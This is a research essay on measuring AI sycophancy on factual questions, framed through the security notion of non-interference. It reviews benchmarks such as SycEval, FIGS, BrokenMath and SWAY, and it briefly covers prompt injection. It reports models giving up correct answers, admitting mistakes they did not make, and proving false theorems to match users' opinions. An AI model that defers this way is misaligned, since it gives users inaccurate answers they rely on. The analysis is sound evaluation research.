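# Measuring sycophancy as the influence of a user's stated opinion on factual answers

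## Non-interference and what it asks of a factual answer

Sycophancy, in research on language models, is a model's tendency to give users the reply they seem to want rather than the reply its information supports. It can appear in comments on a poem, advice about a quarrel or an answer to a chemistry question. The chemistry question is the narrowest case because it has a right answer, which doesn't change when a user adds "I'm fairly sure it's sodium." A model is sycophantic on a factual question when its answer shifts toward the user's stated opinion.

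The everyday meaning of sycophancy is broader. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the update made the model excessively sycophantic, which the company's own published rules prohibit. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models keep to such rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had pushed the model toward sycophancy. Much of what users complained about was flattery, or unearned praise. Flattery is a fault, but it need not affect any factual claim, since a model can call a question brilliant and then answer it correctly. Warmth is a manner of speaking and not a fault. Even a curt model can drop a correct answer as soon as a user disagrees, and of these behaviors only dropping the answer counts as sycophancy on a factual question.

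The rules that GPT-4o broke, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec, separate factual questions from other kinds. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to rely on well-supported evidence when a user asks whether the Earth is flat, and simply to chat, with respect for individual taste, when a user says they like anchovy ice cream. On most moral questions the model should lay out laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. A model that warms to anchovy ice cream in the company of someone who likes it has misled nobody. (A revision of August 18, 2026 also clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.)

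To measure how a user's stated opinion influences a factual answer, we have to specify what the answer would have been without the opinion and which differences count. Computer security has had a precise concept of this kind, called non-interference, since 1982.

### One input that must not matter

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) concerns computers shared by several people, only some of whom have clearance for secrets. It defines one group of users as non-interfering with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

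A two-line program shows the idea. It takes two numbers, `public` and `secret`, and prints a third:

```
x := public + 1
print x
```

With `public` at 3 it prints 4, whatever number `secret` holds, so `secret` does not interfere with the printout. Change the first line to `x := public + secret` and the program prints 3 when the secret is 0 and 8 when it is 5. Anyone who knows the public number can now work out the secret one. A first line reading `x := public + 0 * secret` passes again, although the program reads the secret and calculates with it. What matters is whether the output depends on the secret, and a program may look at anything it likes on the way. (The definition also catches programs that never copy the secret but branch on it, a route that security researchers call an implicit flow.)

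The 1982 definition works by deletion. Let w be a sequence of commands, each with the name of the user who issued it, and let purge(w) be the same sequence after the removal of every command from group G. Then G does not interfere with user v if, for every possible w,

out(w, v) = out(purge(w), v)

where out(w, v) is what v sees once the machine has run w. In other words, v's screen looks just as it would have looked had nobody in G touched the keyboard.

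*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) also gives a version that suits programs better. If a program is run twice from states that agree on everything public, and both runs finish, the final states must also agree on everything public. This version compares two runs with different secrets, whereas the older definition compares a run with one in which the secret input is missing. The difference matters when the input is an opinion.

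### When answers vary by chance

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on an identical prompt can produce different outputs. Every model that works this way would fail a rule that the output must never change.

Probabilistic non-interference requires every outcome that the observer can see to have the same probability under all the inputs that should make no difference. Requiring only that the set of possible outputs stay the same is too weak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that satisfies this weaker rule and is still suspect. It chooses between 0, 1 and the value of a secret bit, and prints its choice. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, but if the system makes each of the three choices with equal probability, the printed number matches the secret two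 times in three. Nearly all language models would also satisfy the weaker rule, because almost any answer is possible after almost any prompt.

For a model, let q be the question and Y the answer. Let e be the evidence in the prompt, which means anything that should change a careful reader's answer, such as data, an argument or a reliable source. Let u be the user's stated opinion, given without supporting reasons. Non-interference then becomes

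P(Y | q, e, u) = P(Y | q, e, u′) for all u and u′.

The evidence, e, is the same on both sides of the condition. A model does not violate the condition when it revises its answer because the user supplied a measurement or a sound argument, since that changes e.

In an invented example, a question has two options, A and B, and B is correct. The table gives the share of runs in which a model chooses each option, first when the user states no opinion (the neutral runs) and then when the user states one.

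| Stated opinion | Model answers A | Model answers B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral run) | 40% | 60% |
| User believes A | 80% | 20% |
| User believes B | 30% | 70% |

Non-interference means that the answer does not depend on the user's stated opinion, so it would require all three rows to be identical. Paired runs, which ask the same question and change only the stated opinion, give answer A 80% of the time with one opinion and 30% with the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. Leakage is the amount by which the answer depends on the opinion. It is zero when non-interference holds, and researchers express it in several units, including bits.

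In the example, a user's belief in A moves the model 40 points from its neutral rate, while a belief in B moves it only 10. The last row violates the condition even though the user's opinion raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 70%. The model has no better grounds for its answer than before. The user happened to be right, and the middle row shows that the same influence lowers the share of correct answers by 40 points when the user is wrong.

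The values of u should include "no opinion", because deleting an input can reveal an influence that replacing it does not. Suppose a model answered A 60% of the time under either opinion and 40% of the time in the neutral run. Comparing the two opinions would show no difference, but Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test would detect the 20-point change caused by the presence of an opinion. Such a model is probably not sycophantic, because its answers do not move toward the user's opinion. Non-interference does not specify a direction of influence, so a contrarian model that moved away from the user's opinion would also fail the test.

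### A matter of integrity

Non-interference became known as a rule about secrecy. SRI, the institute where the theory began, credits it with giving military multilevel security a formal basis. Under that kind of security, nothing that users with top-secret clearance do may show on an unclassified screen. In a test for sycophancy, the factual answer needs protection from the influence of the user's opinion. The opinion itself doesn't need to be kept secret, because the user typed it and the model is free to mention it.

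Security researchers call this integrity. Kenneth Biba's model of the 1970s reversed the rules for secrecy. A secrecy rule stops classified information from flowing down to people without clearance, while Biba's rule stops unreliable information from flowing up into data that people depend on. The equation is the same for both, but a secrecy rule protects the input from the observer and an integrity rule protects the output from the input. Goguen and Meseguer already had an example of an integrity rule in their "security officer" policy, which prevents tampering without hiding anything. One designated user may change the table of permissions, and nobody else's attempts to change it may affect what anyone sees.

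Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, apply the integrity reading of non-interference to programs that call language models. Their main concern is prompt injection, in which a model reads a web page or an email and follows text in it as though it were an instruction. They designed a small programming language that labels every value, with one label for untrusted data, and proved that every program in it satisfies a probabilistic form of non-interference. For integrity, this means that untrusted inputs can influence only the parts of the result labeled untrusted.

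A guarantee like that does not show whether a model is sycophantic. In their language, a conversation takes on the labels of everything that enters it, and the model's reply inherits them. Once an untrusted opinion is in the conversation, the whole reply counts as untrusted, whether or not the opinion affected it. This caution is sensible for an agent with access to a bank account, but it doesn't help someone who mentions a hunch and then wants a reliable answer. The same language can also guarantee non-interference by putting the question in a separate, empty conversation, where the opinion cannot influence the answer. But something has to separate the opinion from the question first, and users tend to put both in one sentence.

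"Untrusted" also has a narrow meaning here, applying only to the user's unsupported claim about the answer to q. The user is still the best authority on what they want to know and how much detail they can use.

### Why one transcript cannot settle it

Suppose a user writes that they believe A, and the model answers A. This transcript alone can't show whether the answer was sycophantic or an ordinary mistake, because the model in the example also answers A 40% of the time when users state no opinion. A transcript in which the model contradicts the user can't show that the model is free of sycophancy either, because the model in the table contradicts one in five of the users who believe A.

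Clarkson and Schneider distinguish policies that apply to one trace, the record of a single execution, from policies that apply to a system's whole set of traces. "Never write to the network after reading from a file" applies to one trace, because the log of a single run either contains a forbidden write or does not. Under non-interference, whether a trace is acceptable depends on whether the system would also produce another trace, the one without the secret commands. Formally, a trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is a member. Non-interference is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, since no single slow run can break it.

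Two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs can be enough to prove a violation of non-interference, at least in a system without randomness. One established way to look for such a pair is to run a program alongside a copy of itself and compare the results. Paired runs of a language model use the same method. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) treats sycophancy, like non-interference, as a property that takes two runs differing in one input to specify.

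Randomness makes the comparison harder. If the model in the example is asked the neutral question twice, its answers differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), even though no opinion was stated. If it is asked once with each opinion, its answers agree 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), despite the gap of 50 points. One pair of sampled answers therefore shows little about the opinion's influence. An experimenter can repeat each run often enough to estimate the frequencies. If the developer gives access to the model's probabilities and the answer is a single letter, the experimenter can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, and one run for each opinion is enough.

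### What to settle before a test

The condition concerns Y, and somebody has to decide what Y is. A model's reply may be several paragraphs long. If Y were the full text, a model that opened with "I can see why you'd think so" would fail on that sentence alone. Security definitions deal with this by treating outputs as equal when they look alike to the observer in question, and adding up the probability of each class of equal outputs. For a factual question the classes are the claims:

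P(Y = A | q, e, u) = the sum of P(r | q, e, u) over all replies r that assert A.

Tone drops out of the calculation, along with length and compliments.

Sorting replies into classes takes judgement. A model that answers B regardless of the user's opinion will reply "no" to "I think it's A, am I right?" and "yes" to the same question about B. Its answer is B both times, so a script that scored only "yes" and "no" would report a violation where none exists. Hedged replies are harder to classify. An experimenter who counts "Most sources say B, but you may well be right" as B could miss a shift towards the user's opinion.

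The measured influence of a user's opinion can depend on how refusals are counted. Suppose a model answers A 40% of the time in a neutral run. With a user who believes A, it still answers A 40% of the time, but it answers B only 20% of the time and declines to answer in the remaining 40%. Discarding the refusals makes the rate of A appear to rise from 40% to 67%, while counting only the A answers makes it appear that nothing changed. Garby and colleagues met the same problem in programs that may never finish. They tried comparing only the runs that finish, but rejected that definition as incorrect and adopted one that tolerates some influence on whether a program finishes. That is too lenient for sycophancy, because when a model declines to answer rather than contradict the user, the opinion has still affected what the user learns. It is simpler to make "no answer" a third value of Y and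 apply the same condition to it.

The condition must also specify which opinions "for all u" covers. "I think it's A", "I'm certain it's A" and "it has to be A, obviously" are different inputs, and a model may keep its answer after the mildest but change it after the firmest, so a test covers only the variants it includes. Those variants should differ only in the opinion. "It's A, because the label says so" also gives a reason, which belongs to e.

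The fairness section of OpenAI's Model Spec has an example of this design. A user asks for a proof of the Pythagorean theorem to be scored from 1 to 5, once with Mike as the student's name and once with Maria. The proof is the same, so the score must be the same, and a 4.5 for Maria after a 5 for Mike is a violation. Replacing the name with a user's stated opinion makes this a paired-run test for sycophancy.

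A model can pass such a test and still be inaccurate or flatter everyone. A model that gave every proof a 5 would pass because it would treat Mike and Maria alike. So would a model that praised every user in the same terms, or one that always gave the wrong answer A to the example question, whatever anyone believed. The condition compares a model's runs with one another, not with the truth, so accuracy and uniform flattery need to be measured separately.

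A complete ban on influence is rarely practical in security, because a login screen, for example, has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords. Goguen and Meseguer therefore included a conditional form, in which a group must not interfere unless the earlier commands meet some condition, for instance that an authorised user has passed on the right to act. Researchers call the deliberate release of secret information declassification. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, which means deciding to treat an untrusted input as trusted. Garby and colleagues illustrate endorsement with an agent that answers email. The subject line of its reply must be trusted, but the agent takes the category for that line from a message that anyone could have sent. Their program maps the category onto a short fixed list of tags and then endorses it, so a malicious sender can only choose among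 the tags.

That justification fails for a factual question, where the whole answer is a choice between two options. Exceptions for a language model need other grounds, and many of the obvious candidates are not exceptions. A user's belief may properly affect which misunderstanding the reply clears up, but the explanation is not part of Y. A user who asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys has changed q, and OpenAI wants the model to write that argument. The difficult case is an opinion from someone likely to know the answer, because that opinion is weak evidence.

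One can write an exception into the condition by naming the permitted part of the opinion, π(u), and requiring equal probabilities only where that part is the same:

P(Y | q, e, u) = P(Y | q, e, u′) whenever π(u) = π(u′).

This reduces to the strict condition when π(u) is empty, but every model satisfies it, however sycophantic, when π(u) is the entire opinion. Garby and colleagues note that their own theorem likewise becomes vacuous once a program may endorse anything. They also criticize an earlier system, FIDES, for relaxing its rules in ways that leave a reviewer unable to tell an intended exception from a leak. Choosing π after seeing the results creates the same problem, because almost any shift toward the user can then pass for reasonable deference.

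## Benchmarks that count agreement with the user

Most published tests of sycophancy do not check the non-interference condition directly. Researchers give a model questions along with a user's opinion, then count how many answers match the opinion, how many change, or how many fewer are correct. All of these counts have been called sycophancy, and they can differ widely for the same model.

### From user profiles to suggested answers

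Perez and colleagues published the best-known early test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each item opens with a short self-introduction by an invented user, followed by a question with two options, one of which fits the user's views. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, a review of the field by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), quotes one such introduction, from a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT. The score is the agreement rate, the share of answers that match the user's view. A model that answered at random would score about 50%.

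This test is easy to score because the model replies with one letter, which a script compares with a key. But many of the questions are about philosophy or politics, where the model has no correct answer to abandon, and Batzner and colleagues warn that persona prompts may conflate sycophancy with personalization. An agreement rate also can't show what the model would have told a user who stated no views, because the test includes no neutral run.

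In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to factual questions and added the missing comparison with answers given when the user states no opinion. They asked five models trivia questions with and without a weakly held opinion, such as "I think the answer is Nitrogen, but I'm really not sure." The opinion either suggested the correct answer, rejected the correct answer or suggested a wrong one. A second language model graded the replies, and the score was the change in accuracy from the neutral run. When asked for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate, GPT-4 correctly answered hydrogen, but when the nitrogen remark was added, it told the user that nitrogen was correct. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. GPT-4 was the most robust of the five models.

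These models are now several generations old, but the paired-run design is still a good one. Sharma and colleagues also tried a challenge that didn't suggest an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A model can admit a mistake without changing its answer, so they separately counted how often the models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

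### One set of answers, three scores

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 four-option questions twice, once in a neutral run and once with a user who names a wrong option for each question.

| Answer in the neutral run | Questions | Correct once the user speaks | User's wrong option | Another wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 46 | 20 | 4 |
| User's wrong option | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
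| Another wrong option | 18 | 2 | 10 | 6 (unchanged) |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 42 | 10 |

The agreement rate is 42% because 42 answers in the second run match the user's. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes, is 36% (20 + 4 + 2 + 10). Accuracy fell 22 points, from 70% to 48%.

The agreement rate includes 12 answers that the opinion did not change. The flip rate excludes those but includes six changes to an option other than the user's. A model that samples its answers will also produce some flips by chance. The loss of accuracy does not count the ten questions on which the model changed from one wrong answer to the user's wrong answer.

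Flip rates also depend on which questions go into the denominator. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) takes the items a model had right and counts a flip only when the model switches to the suggested option. In the example, that is 20 of 70, or 29%. For messages sent after the model has answered, it instead reports an abandon rate, which counts every change from the correct answer, not just changes to the suggested option. That would be 24 of 70, or 34%.

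Averaging changes in accuracy can hide a user's influence, because increases and decreases cancel out. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who mention an answer while asking for help. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model tested, became 14.7 points more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer and 15 points less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. These changes average to about zero, even though accuracy differed by nearly 30 points between the two conditions. The study avoids this problem by reporting the conditions separately.

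Accuracy loss has one clear advantage over leakage and the other scores because it measures harm. A hospital or a school can act on a figure of 22 extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Leakage of the same size might do no damage if the users were usually right.

### When agreement is not influence

A model can agree with its users all the time without being influenced by them. The simplest case is a user who is right. If a model correctly answers B in every neutral run, and answers B again when a user says they believe B, it agrees with the user, but the user's opinion hasn't changed its answer.

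The model may also share the user's mistake, as it does on 12 questions in the table. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a medical study of 1.2 million trials, includes a single-turn test in which the model receives a question with a false claim. A judge model labels the reply sycophantic if it is wrong and aligns with the claim. This rule doesn't distinguish a misconception the model already had from one it picked up from the user. In the study's multi-turn test, the model answers before it sees the claim, and the researchers keep only the trials in which that first answer was correct, which excludes shared mistakes. The single-turn rule would give 42% for the answers in the table, while a rule that counted only correct answers the model abandoned for the user's claim would give 29%.

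The order of the options can also affect the agreement rate. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) report in *Playing Devil's Advocate* that Gemma 2 27B has a 93% bias toward option A. A model that ignored both the user's view and the content of the options, and picked A on 93 of every 100 questions, would have an agreement rate of 93% if the option matching the user's view were always A, and 7% if it were always B.

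Kelkar and colleagues control for models' preference for particular option letters by showing each of their 300 philosophy questions twice, with the options in both orders, so that a model that chose by letter alone would score exactly 50%. On this balanced set, Gemma agreed with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B agreed 84% of the time. These rates still include any views that the models would have expressed to anyone. An agreement rate above chance is evidence of influence only if the stated opinions are unrelated to what the model would have said anyway, for instance because the experimenter assigned them at random.

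### Rebuttals and longer conversations

Tests with more than one turn can use the model's own first answer as the neutral run. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) is a much-used test of this kind, built from mathematics problems and medical questions. The tested model answers, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. A language model then writes a rebuttal that argues for an invented wrong answer if the first answer was right, and for the true answer if it was wrong. The tested model replies, and the grader marks the new answer. A change from right to wrong is called "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right is called "progressive." Both count toward the overall sycophancy rate.

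The rebuttals come in four strengths. The weakest only contradicts the model, the next adds a claim of expertise, the third adds a justification, and the strongest adds a made-up citation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the protocol, delivers each rebuttal both after the model's answer and in a fresh conversation just before the question, so every valid question gets eight rebuttals.

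Only the plain contradiction is a stated opinion under the non-interference condition. A justification or citation, even an invented one, is a reason and so belongs to the evidence e. A model that can't look up the citation might sensibly give it some weight. Fanous and colleagues found the highest regressive rates with the citation rebuttals, so SycEval partly measures susceptibility to fake evidence. That susceptibility is a real fault, but a test of deference to opinion should keep it separate.

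Researchers disagree about whether progressive changes belong in the score. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that a model is right to correct itself after a valid challenge. They reran the strongest rebuttal on 400 SycEval questions with a current model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and manually checked 20 cases that SycEval's method had flagged and their own judge had cleared. In nine of them, the model had corrected a wrong answer. I don't think this is decisive.

  

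The citation in the strongest rebuttal is fake even when the answer it supports is correct, so a model that switches to it may be right for a bad reason. A grade of "wrong, then right" doesn't show whether the model rechecked its work or gave in to the user.

The other 11 cases were grading errors. The model had kept its correct answer, but the grader marked the second reply wrong because its wording or format differed from the reference. The results depended heavily on the grader. The method flagged 93 of the 400 questions with GPT-4o as the grader, but 40 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same replies. Only 29 questions were flagged with both graders.

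The wording of the prompts also affects the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that models gave in at different rates to rebuttals placed before the question and rebuttals placed after the answer, mostly because of whether the rebuttal named a target answer and little because of the timing. Moving the instruction about output format also changed how often models gave in. Models gave in at every strength of rebuttal, so the behavior is real, but a detail of the template can change which model appears more sycophantic.

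*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) varies the pressure more systematically. It has 600 multiple-choice items built on 272 distinct questions, in eight domains and three tiers of difficulty. It applies three kinds of pressure to each item (an expression of doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion), each in three fixed paraphrases. It also measures "correction selectivity," the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. A model that accepted 90% of correct suggestions and 85% of wrong ones would be willing to update but hardly selective. Results for seven assistants confirm that a model can be willing to update without being selective.

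Selectivity is reasonable to want from an assistant, but it conflicts with strict non-interference. A model whose answers did not depend on the user's opinion would never change its answer because of a bare suggestion, right or wrong. A benchmark that rewards selectivity therefore permits some influence from the user's opinion.

The FIGS benchmark, from September 2026, comes closest to ordinary use. Of its 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 test whether the model responds properly to the user's feelings. In each scenario, a language model plays a user with a profile, a texting style and a plan for applying pressure. The simulated user sends five messages, adapting to what the assistant says, and the assistant replies to each. A judge model then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4, where 1 is a pass and anything higher is a failure. Separate rules cover giving in to insistence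 and refusing to update on new evidence, so the judge can pass an assistant that changes its answer because the user gave it good evidence.

The eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios under a plain system prompt. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini's rate to 7.4%, but raised its rate of failing to respond to the user's feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed them.

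FIGS's failure rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often sycophancy occurs. The researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version on which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had failed. That model is also one of the eight tested, so the selection probably raises its failure rate more than the others'. FIGS also covers unearned praise and lopsided advice, which need not affect any factual answer. It has no neutral run, so the judge has to infer from one conversation that the pressure caused the change. That inference is reasonable when a model reverses itself straight after "I need you to take my side."

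A simple flip count would do worse on such conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues applied the flip count from SYCON Bench, an earlier multi-turn benchmark, to 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence. It recorded a flip in 25 of them, including 14 that their own judge had passed.

### Screening the questions and matching the prompts

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, began with 2,476 four-option questions in science, medicine and engineering. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly with no opinion stated, and still chose the correct answer after they swapped its letter, and then its text, with those of each wrong option in turn. This screening removes questions where the model would have chosen the user's wrong option anyway, either by mistake or because it favors a particular letter.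 They then stated each of the three wrong options as the user's opinion, and counted a question as showing sycophancy if any of these opinions made the model prefer the user's option to the correct one.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with at least one of three wrong opinions on 32.8% of the questions that passed the screens. This is a worst-case rate. The average success rate of a single wrong opinion must be between 10.9% (if only one opinion worked on each of those questions) and 32.8% (if all three did). Chen and colleagues read the model's preferences directly from its internal scores, so random sampling did not affect the results.

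The screens remove every question on which the model is unsure or mistaken, and a user's opinion may have the most influence on those questions.

In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) instead redefine sycophancy as an answer change caused by the user stating a belief. They say that agreement is not sycophantic when the model would have given the same answer without the stated belief. This is nearly the non-interference condition with a direction added. To apply the definition, they paired each item from Perez and colleagues with a copy that omits the user's belief. They also balanced the 8,234 matched items so that the option agreeing with the user has each of the two labels equally often.

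Their main score, the belief push, uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Let s be the logit of the option that agrees with the user minus the logit of the other option. Then

belief push = s(with the belief) − s(without it).

For two options, s equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model answers A 40% of the time in the neutral run and 80% of the time when the user believes A, s rises from ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 to ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, a push of about 1.79. If the user instead believes B, and the share of B answers rises from 60% to 70%, the push is 0.44. A positive push means the model moved toward the user's opinion, and a negative push means it moved away.

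Hassani and colleagues also report a coarser score, the nudge shift, which is the change in how often the model's top choice agrees with the user. In the second case it would be zero, because B was the top choice all along. The finer score therefore detects influence that a count of final answers misses. It has a weakness of its own, since the researchers report the mean over all items, and a push of +1 on one question cancels a push of −1 on another. A mean of zero is compatible with a good deal of influence. (The SWAY score compares two opposite opinions, where the belief push compares an opinion with none.)

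### False theorems and the instruction to prove them

In *BrokenMath*, a benchmark first released in October 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) test models on harder questions, which ask them to prove false mathematical statements. A language model altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist refined or discarded the results, leaving 501 problems. A reply counts as sycophantic if it offers a proof without detecting the flaw. GPT-5 did this on 28.5% of the problems, the lowest rate of the 11 models tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did it on 70.1%.

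A model might produce a false proof because it can't tell that the statement is false. On the proof problems, GPT-5's rate of false proofs was 20.8% where it could solve the original version and 47.2% where it could not, which suggests that some of the failures are ordinary mathematical mistakes. To check for this, Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the negation of each false statement, and it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. They conclude that the prompt determines what the model does, and that this dependence constitutes sycophancy.

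The check shows that Qwen3-4B will argue for whichever side it is told to. It does not establish whether the model defers to the user's opinion, because the two prompts, "prove P" and "prove not-P", differ in the task as well as in the implied belief. In the notation of the non-interference condition, the experiment changed q along with u. A model that reliably follows instructions but does not defer to opinions would give the same result. An attempted disproof is also weaker evidence than a correct one, since the model could begin it without having recognized that P is false.

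Two of the paper's other experiments suggest that the models were at least partly obeying the request for a proof. When the researchers told models to check a problem's correctness before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.4 points, or about half, even though the user still presented the false statement as true. In the other experiment, they edited the conversation so that the false theorem seemed to be the model's own, but the user still asked for a proof. If deference to the user's belief were the main cause, the rates should have dropped. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B barely changed, and the weaker models accepted the false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 points.

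A cleaner test would keep the request the same and vary only the user's stated belief. The user could ask "Is this statement true?" in every run, adding "I think it is" in one, "I think it isn't" in another and nothing in a third. BrokenMath measures well the risk that someone who submits a false theorem will get back a convincing proof, and it makes little difference to that person whether the model was obeying the request or deferring to their opinion. The remedy does depend on the cause, because a model that obeys too readily needs to learn to check what it is asked to prove, while a model that defers to opinions needs to learn to disregard them.

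## Comparing answers under opposite opinions: the SWAY score

Comparing paired runs with opposite user opinions requires no answer key, so it also works on questions with no agreed answer. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, April 2026) turns this comparison into a score for how much a model's answers differ under the two opinions.

### Counterfactual invariance

Machine learning already had a name for the underlying requirement. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, began from stress tests, in which a researcher alters a part of the input that ought to make no difference and checks whether the prediction changes. A program that rates the sentiment of a sentence, for example, should give the same rating when "he" becomes "she". Let Z be the irrelevant feature, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and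 nothing else had changed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

If Z is the user's stated opinion and f is the model's answer, this is the two-run version of non-interference for a model without randomness.

The equation compares two versions of the same input, which is stricter than comparing two groups of inputs. A sentiment program could give sentences about men and sentences about women the same distribution of ratings and still change its rating of many individual sentences when the gender is swapped. Veitch and colleagues point out that equal distributions don't guarantee equality in each case, and this limitation applies to SWAY.

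Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write an invariance constraint for sycophancy itself, as part of a case for training models on relations between their answers. They use two relations. R holds between two prompts that mean the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and S holds between two answers that mean the same thing. A pair of prompts x₁ and x₂, with answers y₁ and y₂, then gets the score

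φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. So φ is −1 when two matching prompts get different answers. It is 0 in every other case, including when the prompts have nothing to do with each other.

Unlike probabilistic non-interference, which applies to the probabilities of answers, this constraint applies to individual answers. A model that answers A 40% of the time, whatever the user believes, satisfies non-interference, but its average φ is −0.48 because its sampled answers differ by chance. The average can be zero only if the model always gives the same answer. The model in the earlier invented example, whose answers depend on the user's opinion, averages −0.62.

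### How the score works

SWAY starts by choosing one possible answer as the reference. Call it A. The score is

S = log₁₀ [ (P(A | opinion for A) + τ) / (P(A | opinion against A) + τ) ]

where τ is a small constant, 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the model gives answer A equally often under both opinions. A score of 1 means that it gives A ten times as often when the user favors A, and −1 means ten times as often when the user opposes it.

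Bhalla and Gligorić insert the opinion as a short remark just before the instruction about how to answer. They vary its certainty (possible, probable or certain) and its grammatical form. On one dataset, the four forms at the highest certainty are a plain statement ("It's certainly A"), a statement with a tag ("Certainly it's A, isn't it?"), an imperative ("Consider that it's certainly A") and a question ("Isn't it certainly A?"). Each remark has a negated version, which makes 12 pairs. None of the remarks gives a reason, so the evidence e, in the notation of non-interference, stays the same.

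The prompts come from three datasets, 500 from each. AITA consists of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the reference answer is that they were. LFQA asks which of two machine-written responses to a question is better, and the reference is the response labeled A. DebateQA has yes-or-no questions from debate websites, such as whether video games make kids smarter, and the reference is "yes". The six models were limited to one token per answer and ran at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. P is therefore the share of a dataset's 500 prompts on which a model answers A, not its probability of answering A to any one question.

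The table gives each model's average over the 12 pairs of remarks, calculated from the full results.

| Model | AITA | LFQA | DebateQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

Nearly all the averages are positive, so the models usually moved toward the user's opinion. Mistral's 0.52 on AITA means it blamed the poster about 3.3 times as often when the user did. Greater certainty generally raised the scores, most clearly on LFQA, where Claude Opus rose from 0.02 after "Maybe it's A" to 1.17 after "It's certainly A". The models' ranking depends heavily on the dataset. For example, Claude Haiku has the second-highest average on LFQA and the lowest on DebateQA.

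### What sets the size of a score

The highest score in the study is 5.97, for Mistral on LFQA with the imperative at full certainty. With 500 prompts, the smallest share above zero is 0.2%, so a score above 2.70 is possible only if the model never gave the reference answer when the user opposed it. About 93% against 0% yields 5.97 when the constant τ is 10⁻⁶. If Mistral had given the reference answer on one of those 500 prompts, the score would have been 2.67, and with a τ of 10⁻³ it would have been 2.97. Mistral did follow the remark almost every time, but τ accounts for more than half of the score. It also inflates Mistral's LFQA average, which would fall from 1.35 to 1.07 with that one change.

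The choice of reference answer can matter even more. For example, a model might pick A on every prompt when the user favors A, and on 90% of prompts when the user favors B. With A as the reference, it scores log₁₀(1/0.9), or 0.05. With B as the reference, it scores 5.0, because it picks B on 10% of prompts when the user favors B and on none when the user favors A. The difference in percentage points is ten with either reference, and a difference in log odds would also be the same size for both.

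Shifts toward and away from the user cancel in S, as they do in the mean belief push. If opposite opinions change a model's answers on 200 of the 500 prompts, 100 in the user's direction and 100 against it, S is zero. Veitch and colleagues describe this gap, which exists because SWAY pools the prompts before it takes the ratio. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sycophancy varies with the wording of prompts, avoids the problem by taking the absolute difference between each pair of variants for each item before averaging. That method would give 0.4 for the answers here. However, absolute differences never cancel, so a model that samples its answers gets a positive score from chance alone.

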